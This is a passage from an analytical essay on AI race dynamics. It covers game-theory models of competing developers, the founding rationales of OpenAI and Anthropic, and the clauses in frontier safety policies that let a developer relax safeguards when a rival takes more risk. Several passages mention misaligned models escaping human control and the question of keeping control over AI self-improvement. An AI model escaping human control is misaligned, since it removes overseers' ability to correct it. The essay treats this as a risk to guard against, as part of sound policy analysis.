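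*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however severe, may not make every developer wait. A developer that loses the race suffers the catastrophe too, so if it expects its rival to go ahead, it has less reason to hold back than the size of the danger suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

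The race objection therefore holds in theory when the race is close and there is strong enmity or distrust between developers. No model can show whether Anthropic's attempt to be the safer company has sped up the real race, because that is a historical question.

### What happens when the teams differ

The comparative argument assumes that one developer is more careful than another, but no team in *Racing to the Precipice* is inherently more careful. The teams share the same enmity and the same attitude to disaster, and differ only in capability. The leader ends up safer than the runner-up would have been, but only because its lead lets it take more precautions. If the two teams swapped capabilities, they would swap safety levels too. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity in a footnote as a possible refinement.

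*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries competing to deploy a risky technology. The countries also have the same level of enmity, so neither is more conscientious, but one understands the technology better. In each period a country can deploy or wait, and waiting gives it a chance to learn more. If it deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build, it is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both countries. The country that is behind has to take a larger risk to achieve the same performance. This makes the rival more dangerous, as the comparative argument requires, but because it knows less about the technology rather than because it cares less about the harm.

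If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too primitive to give it much chance, the laggard waits, and danger increases if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance, it gambles, and danger falls if it catches up, because it can compete without taking such large risks. Some evidence from human players is consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's position in the race and their opponent's earlier moves affected how often they chose the unsafe option, but their measured appetite for risk did not predict it.

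Stafford and colleagues also find a motive that closely resembles the comparative argument. A leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappeared when they changed the model so that each country suffered only from its own accidents. However, deploying early for this reason doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because the leader compares outcomes only for itself and counts losing the race as a harm.

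Their model also implies that publishing safety research, which a developer could leave the race to do instead of deploying, can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds off, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that moves the technology from just above one of these thresholds to just below it makes each deployment safer but raises the overall risk, because more countries deploy, though large improvements still reduce it.

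### When a careful leader lowers the risk

Under the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, if the leader drops out and only one rival remains, that rival has no one to race and can choose full safety. The 80% risk that the leader cited as the alternative existed only because the leader was competing.

If the leader has two rivals and leaves the race, the runner-up becomes the new leader, and its safety depends on its lead over the third team. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the risk is 60% if the leader stays. If the leader leaves, the risk rises to 80% when the third team is 0.1 behind the runner-up and falls to 20% when it is 0.4 behind. The leader therefore lowers the risk by staying if its lead over the runner-up is larger than the runner-up's lead over the third team. The model draws capabilities at random, so either gap is equally likely to be the larger. With three or more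 teams, the leader's departure leaves the risk unchanged on average.

The comparative argument is stronger if the rival is reckless by temperament. Suppose the rival always chooses a safety level of 0.3, whatever anyone else does. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can win at any level below 0.5, so it can cut the chance of disaster from 70% to about 50%. A lead of 0.7 would allow full safety. The careful developer should use its whole lead for precautions, since finishing earlier than it needs to win does nothing for safety.

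The teams in this model get their leads by luck. A real company has to build its lead by making more powerful AI models, and its rivals will see it doing so. The calculation also assumes that the first AI ends the race, so the careful developer displaces its rival completely.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops that last assumption. Three identical labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and every lab's work adds to the danger, even that of labs that finish late. When all three race, each spends 50% of its computing power this way and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from an illustrative scenario. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the others cut theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low share would reduce it to 6%.

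So restraint by one lab lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer creates. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, Gan's assumptions imply that the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. But under the same assumptions, the restrained lab's chance of winning the commercial prize drops from one in three to around 1%.

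Gan finds that when one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if that prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 3 times that amount for three labs and 15 times for five, so labs in a crowded industry are more likely to speed up when one of them slows down.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about setting an example. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). The race is riskier when there are more firms. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, according to the summary in UChicago News, *Competition may push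 AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. This is the best theoretical support I know of for a careful developer entering the race, but it supports a developer that is visibly committed to going slower, while the comparative argument is usually made for keeping up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader's slowdown can lead to lasting restraint or be wasted, depending on the rival's strategy. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger begins when the most capable model gets ahead of safety research. If the danger does firms little harm compared with the profits from advancing, both race. If it does them great harm, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria. In one example of this middle case, the leader slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches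 up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received from racing all along.

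## OpenAI and Anthropic, each founded as the safer alternative

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who distrusted the company that was then ahead. The founders explained their reasoning in emails and essays, so we can see which premises of the comparative argument they relied on. We can also compare some of those premises with what happened after the founders began competing.

### Someone other than Google

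In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The exchange surfaced in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

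Altman took the first premise for granted and barely argued for the second, that the rival's AI would be more dangerous. He and Musk worried mostly about Google's power. Altman wanted to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought a future with widely distributed power was the safest. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the race model, this objection to a particular rival winning would count as enmity.

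They spent little time on the third option. Altman said the project would support all regulation. He was planning a public letter on the subject but thought it should wait until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to back the letter then.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff before it had built anything. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founding team got a $100,000 raise the next day. Two months later Musk approved still higher offers, writing that otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind" and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule may help a company win, but anyone who follows it will overestimate *q*, the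 chance that the rival deploys, and will find the comparative argument convincing too often.

DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat, also had founders who took the risks of AI seriously. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was worried about its dangers years before OpenAI existed. In a January 2016 email to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that OpenAI's plan to give its AI away was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told his colleagues it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

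### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018, according to the software developer Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it before OpenAI did, the company said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

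This is the kind of exit condition Saunders recommends to anyone who uses a race to justify dangerous work. If OpenAI kept the promise, the leader would have one less competitor when a close race is most dangerous, and could spend the extra time on safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, and OpenAI would never have to step aside if it stayed ahead.

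OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as evidence of the company's good incentives, alongside a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The new document doesn't revoke the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company no longer lists the clause among the principles that guide its work.

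OpenAI's leaders now talk about rivalry differently. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman thinks the industry must put egos and competition aside to deal with safety. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposes shared safety standards, which could do more than one company's withdrawal because they would bind everyone. The standards would also require less of OpenAI than the Charter did, because OpenAI would keep competing.

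### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to former employees, the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some of these former employees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei.

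Anthropic's founders had already done a good deal to speed up AI. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits members of its founding team with showing that AI models improve predictably as they get larger, and with leading the work to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

The argument in that essay is mostly about research. Anthropic expected many of the most serious dangers to appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers could not study them in small ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that another AI gives based on written principles. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, people would need large models to prove it. Researchers also need to inspect a model's internals and change its training, so renting access to another company's model would not be enough.

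Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded researchers might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that if they were too cautious, they would only ever study models far behind the frontier. The company also did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. It described an optimistic scenario in which existing safety methods are nearly sufficient, an intermediate one that requires a large scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. It said it should always act as though this scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That standard is demanding because Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed.

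This is a reason to build a frontier model, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic should sell one. A reader commenting on *Anthropic core views on AI safety* made this objection in 2023, arguing that releasing Claude to the public would only intensify the race, and that if the purpose was to pay for research, Anthropic should say so. Money is part of the answer, because frontier models are expensive to train.

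Another answer, from Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that a successful company can change how its competitors behave. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry, and it can argue for suitable laws. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and denies that it means trying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

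A race to the top can therefore reduce total risk even if the careful developer displaces nobody. In the worked example, deploying without displacing the rival raised the total risk from 18% to 22.1%. But if deploying also led the rival to be more careful, the total would stay at 18% if the rival's risk fell from 20% to about 15%. On these numbers, Anthropic would have to cut its rivals' risk by about a quarter through example and persuasion to avoid adding to the total, and by more if its own model's risk were above the assumed 5%.

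Amodei still uses the argument about a worse rival when he compares countries. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What other companies copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie safeguards to what a model can do. Also that month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies, and Meta published one in February 2025.

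The order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and developers made the Seoul promises to governments. Adopting a similar policy also doesn't show that a company became more careful, especially since some policies let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor takes more risk.

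A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and by November the company had begun working with such evaluators. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. If the companies comply, Anthropic would have influenced them quickly, but so far the steps are only a recommendation.

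Amodei also describes using hiring to influence other companies. When candidates say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check this. It is plausible, though, because AI companies do react quickly when they might lose researchers, as they did in December 2015 with offers of money.

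Anthropic sometimes had to catch up with OpenAI. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI made departing employees sign secret agreements not to criticise it, and OpenAI dropped them. Anthropic had used similar agreements, and said in July that it was removing them, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disclosed that they existed. Both companies changed their practices more because they were exposed than because anyone had set a good example.

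Anthropic's influence on policy is similarly mixed. In 2024 it used its standing as a frontier developer to weaken SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It asked legislators to prevent the state from punishing companies for poor precautions before any harm was imminent, and they accepted most of its requests. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. OpenAI, its main rival, opposed the bill.

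### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

In its early years Anthropic gave many people, including Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the company, the impression that it would stay slightly behind the leaders. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 left him believing Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company aimed to be near the front, but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race.

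Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Claude 2, released in 2023, was still generally weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

The episode supports both sides. As the first premise predicts, Anthropic's restraint did not stop a competitor's public release. But it probably delayed by around half a year the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT, because a popular product set off that rush, not an unreleased model. The delay was a modest gain, though it came from one small company acting alone.

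Anthropic stopped holding back from advancing the frontier in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than competitors' models on most common tests. Later Claude releases have regularly advanced the frontier further. Some employees have since described the earlier approach as a strategic priority at the time, never a commitment. Carlsmith thinks breaking a promise would count against Anthropic, but he doesn't think the evidence settles whether it made and broke one. Because the company made sacrifices to hold back, he believes its reluctance was genuine, though other considerations could outweigh it. He also considers benefiting from that reluctance different from breaking a promise.

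This seems fair as a judgement of honesty, but whether anyone lied matters less to the comparative argument. The investors and employees who accepted the idea of a careful company in second place got a company with a much larger effect on the race than the one they had agreed to support. If a developer will hold back only until doing so becomes a disadvantage, its supporters should expect less restraint from it.

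Nobody has a good estimate of how much the change sped up Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI, Google and others were already investing heavily, and we can't tell from the timing of their releases what they would have done without Claude. Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

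Commercial pressure makes such sacrifices harder to repeat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's filing for its stock-market listing to mean that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks it can slow down without losing to rivals only if everyone must slow down, but a company in that position will speed up until such a law takes effect.

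### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025 Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. His essay about the move defends Anthropic's existence but takes a very dark view of what the company is doing, so it is a useful test of whether someone can consistently hold both positions.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. A frontier company can do some things that outsiders can't do, or can't do as well. It can study its own models and publish alarming results, set norms for testing, argue credibly for regulation or a pause, and turn its resources to alignment research at the right moment. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value exceeds the harm the company does by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. He feels worse about the current situation when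 he imagines it without Anthropic.

He is less sure of this than he would like. The comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he worries that the company has hired too many of the people who care about safety. He is also skeptical of any scenario in which Anthropic does the right thing even when doing so would cripple its business.

But Carlsmith gives the technology a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to that outcome. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that no developer has an adequate plan. The plans he knows of amount to hoping that alignment turns out to be easy, or getting AI systems to solve it while people struggle to check their work. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify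 the danger. The only viable justification he sees is the prospect that someone else will build superintelligence, and he warns that people can abuse this argument, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action.

Carlsmith's views are compatible because some concern absolute risk and others marginal risk. He thinks a well-run world would forbid Anthropic's project along with all the others, but that in the actual world Anthropic may still make the outcome slightly better, so he doesn't think it should shut down unilaterally now. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out and turn to advocacy or published alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

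Carlsmith also separates the company's effect from his own. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job can be an exception. He thinks several people working on safety at AI companies are right to be there, even at companies he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He faces George's problem with a better job on offer, because he would work on how Claude behaves rather than on making it more powerful.

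One reader replied that the essay reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the considerations differently. Carlsmith had discussed working for restraint from outside, and argued that insiders can promote it too, by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. A reader raised a more damaging question by asking what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race. The essay doesn't specify any. Without them, neither Carlsmith nor Anthropic has a way to notice when the justification has expired, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos failed to notice when theirs did.

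### Every safer company is another competitor

Some of Anthropic's former allies now think its strategy has failed. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, joined more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

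The most careful company can still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe if it is also the most likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 60% chance of being first and a 10% chance of losing control if it is, while a rival has a 20% chance of being first and a 20% chance of losing control. Anthropic then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the rival 4. Defenders will say that the total risk would be higher if the rival were ahead. Critics will ask how much later anyone would have built superintelligence if Anthropic had not been competing for the lead.

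The history of the companies supports the critics' case. DeepMind's founders worried about superintelligence, OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said he wanted to build safer AI. Each group could name a rival it trusted less, and each new company gave the others another rival to fear. In most versions of the race model, adding a team makes disaster more likely.

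Counting companies overstates the effect somewhat, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and would presumably have gone on building models there. But a new company also brings in new money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total fundraising by October 2026 at $141 billion, and it seems very unlikely that investors would have put all of that into its competitors. Some of the money pays for safety research, the benefit Carlsmith counts on, but much of it buys computing power for more capable models.

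Counting competitors isn't enough to decide whether Anthropic should close now. Closing it would differ from never having founded it, because its rivals have grown and its customers would move to them. On the other hand, if such a valuable company shut down for fear of causing human extinction, governments and its rivals' employees would probably take that fear more seriously.

In February 2026, a dispute over military use provided a small test of what happens when Anthropic steps back. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military access to its AI, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. On 28 February, OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War to fill the gap. The government got another supplier, much as the older chemist warned George that someone else would take the job if he refused it. Anthropic's refusal also led some users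 to boycott ChatGPT in favour of Claude.

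## Safety policies that loosen when a competitor takes more risk

A safety policy commits a developer to holding a model back until its safeguards match its dangers. Keeping that commitment puts the developer at a disadvantage if competitors release their models anyway, so several of the best-known policies include an exception for that situation. Each exception makes a company rule out of the argument that a less careful rival would deploy instead, and its wording sets in advance how much the company must prove before it accepts more risk.

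### The clauses compared

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out what a good policy should contain. It worried that such policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not, so it suggested a clause that would let a developer keep making its models more capable under strict conditions. Anthropic (2023) had published the first policy a week earlier, with an exception for extreme emergencies. It replaced this with a broader exception in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also included an exception the following April.

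| Clause | Trigger | Required disclosure | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell employees, the board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe | Rigorous testing and work on protective measures continue; no ceiling on risk |
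| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's own models | None stated, but Anthropic must invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate |
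| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change publicly and share evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger | Safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, and overall risk does not meaningfully rise |

METR's clause requires the most candour. The developer must admit that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe, and accept responsibility for going ahead anyway. It must also keep working with governments on limits that would bind it. That requirement answers the objection that developers assume they can only deploy or let a rival deploy, without having tried an alternative. But METR set no limit on how dangerous the developer's own models could become, and it asked the developer to be candid only with employees, directors and officials,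 not with the public.

Anthropic's first clause came closest to the full comparative argument. It applied only if the rival was close to causing a catastrophe and AI was useful in stopping it, so Anthropic would have needed some reason to think that loosening its rules would reduce the danger from the rival. The clause would have been very hard to invoke against an ordinary competitor such as OpenAI.

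The 2024 clause no longer required Anthropic to show that loosening its own policy would help to stop anyone. Any developer could trigger the clause, even one that had not yet crossed the threshold. The justification was that, given the rival's conduct, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". That is sometimes true, but the rival's conduct doesn't guarantee it, because two equally dangerous models can carry almost twice the risk of one.

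Anthropic had rejected this kind of reasoning a year earlier. Its 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels according to how much danger they added to a world without advanced AI. A model could move down a level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but not because other companies' language models were just as dangerous. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

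Part of this principle survived in 2024. Anthropic still assessed Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against what people could do with online resources from 2023, so a rival's new release could not make Claude look harmless. But the release could reduce the safeguards Claude needed once Anthropic had found it dangerous. OpenAI takes a similar approach. It counts a model as highly capable in biology or chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats compared with the tools of 2021, and the competitor clause applies only after that finding. This is better than letting rivals' releases change the whole assessment, because the company still has to record that its model is dangerous.

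OpenAI's clause has the firmest limits. OpenAI can loosen its rules only after a rival has crossed a threshold, not on a forecast that it will, and only in the area where the rival crossed it, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's safeguards may come close to the rival's but must remain stronger. This prevents a spiral that Anthropic's 2024 wording allowed, in which two developers take turns lowering their safeguards, each citing the other.

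This rule would be hard to apply. OpenAI would have to compare its safeguards with a rival's, but it can usually see only what the rival publishes. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's basic standard, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, for not specifying how much assurance is enough. Without a clearer standard, two companies could each claim to be more protective than the other. An internal group of OpenAI leaders assesses the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can overrule the group.

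Under the framework, the same internal group also considers the existing risk from other companies' dangerous models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's recklessness could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause or announcing a change. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it may redact them.

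Google DeepMind's exception is looser than any in the table. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends safeguards for the whole industry and says DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. The entire framework is therefore provisional, but it doesn't name an event that would change it. Meta's framework, published the same month, includes the comparison with competitors in its risk threshold. Its most serious category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which arguably excludes a model that only matches what a competitor has already released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with safety policies, so a condition that depends on all the others would be hard to meet.

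### Whether anyone has used them

No company appears to have formally invoked its clause. This is modest evidence of restraint, because Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's both require some form of acknowledgement. It may also mean that companies have easier ways to get the same result. A company can take rivals into account in an ordinary safety decision, or it can rewrite its policy, so a clause is useful only if invoking it is easier than rewriting the policy.

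Both companies have been changing their rules. Anthropic has replaced the 2024 footnote, and version 3.4 of its policy, in effect from July 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Earlier that year, Anthropic decided to stop promising a unilateral pause.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need, and had said it would halt development until it did. The competitor clause nevertheless reserves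 OpenAI's right to relax the requirements for Critical models, although OpenAI had not yet written those requirements.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says the company is working on a new framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The 2025 clause may not remain in its present form. Safety cases could make the clause harder to use, since an argument that a model is safe enough has to include claims about the model itself. The clause could also be built into safety cases if OpenAI allowed a rival's model to count as evidence.

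### Where the marginal-risk test came from

The idea behind these clauses became prominent in a different dispute over whether companies should release open-weight models. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Critics feared that criminals and terrorists would use open-weight models to write malware or plan biological attacks. In early 2024 the US government was preparing a report on the subject, and much of the evidence consisted of demonstrations that a model could produce something dangerous.

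Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that such demonstrations failed to compare the models with other sources of the same information. If a would-be attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little danger. They proposed measuring how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology.

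*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk added by releasing an open model. An analyst specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk and how strong the defences would be without open models. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that releasing a model adds risk, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

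In phishing, criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. An analyst would ask how many convincing messages criminals can already produce and how many of them email filters stop, because a demonstration that a model can write a phishing email doesn't settle either question. If the filters catch AI-written messages as easily as the old kind, an open model adds little to the threat. If the new messages get through, the analyst would then ask how quickly the filters could improve.

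Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and scams, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed how much open models added to the risk of most of them. In some cases they thought experience with earlier technology showed that the added risk was low. But their main conclusion was that the research was too weak to show how large the added risk was, and they expected the answer to change as models and defences improved.

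The companies' policies turned additional risk, which Kapoor and colleagues had used to measure harm, into a reason to proceed. When evidence was missing, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers had more work to do. Anthropic's 2024 clause instead allowed the company to presume that the additional risk was small if a rival was dangerous. OpenAI's policy required an assessment rather than a presumption, but the assessment was left to OpenAI, which had an interest in deploying the model.

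The test also moved from misuse to other kinds of danger, where it works less well. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so once a capable model without safeguards is freely available, the marginal risk from a second can be close to zero. But a misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker choosing it. If two companies each deploy a model that might escape human control, the second adds another chance for something to go wrong, even if the first is worse. One of the concerns about AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is keeping human control of the AI system, but the clause applies the same conditions to self-improvement as to biology and cybersecurity.

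The comparison is most convincing when the dangerous capability is already public and nobody can withdraw it. A careful developer would then burden its users to keep attackers from something they already have. The comparison is much weaker when the rival's model is still in development, is available to only a few customers, or could be withdrawn next week. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply in all of these situations.

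### Lighter checks for models behind the frontier

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote a newer proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They suggest basing the amount of checking an open-weight model gets on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at the same level would go through standardised tests. One well below that level would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the open-source community.

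This reserves effort for the models most likely to add something new, and small developers could hardly afford a full audit of every release. However, as the frontier advances, a model that would have needed an outside audit one year could qualify for the lightest checks the next without becoming any less capable.

That is reasonable if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but a more capable closed model doesn't necessarily give it to them. The closed model may refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can monitor users and close accounts. An open-weight model with half the ability and no working safeguards could be more useful to a terrorist than the closed model. How far the open-weight model trails the frontier therefore doesn't measure its marginal risk, which depends on what help an attacker can actually obtain.

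Tse and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They want developers to test open-weight models after deliberately retraining them for harmful uses, and to treat them as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed models. They also keep an absolute rule that developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines. But lighter checks are more likely to miss such a model, so the rule works only if the simplified evaluation is good enough to catch it.

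A developer can also release a model in stages instead of choosing between full release and none. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer worried about a less careful rival could do the same, gaining some users and some evidence before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

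### How small additions become a large risk

If a safety policy limits only the risk added by each release, the total risk can keep growing even when every release meets the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy permits any model that adds no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. If ten releases each add the full 1% and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. After 69 such releases, a catastrophe is more likely than not.

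| Releases | Risk added by the latest model alone | Total risk |
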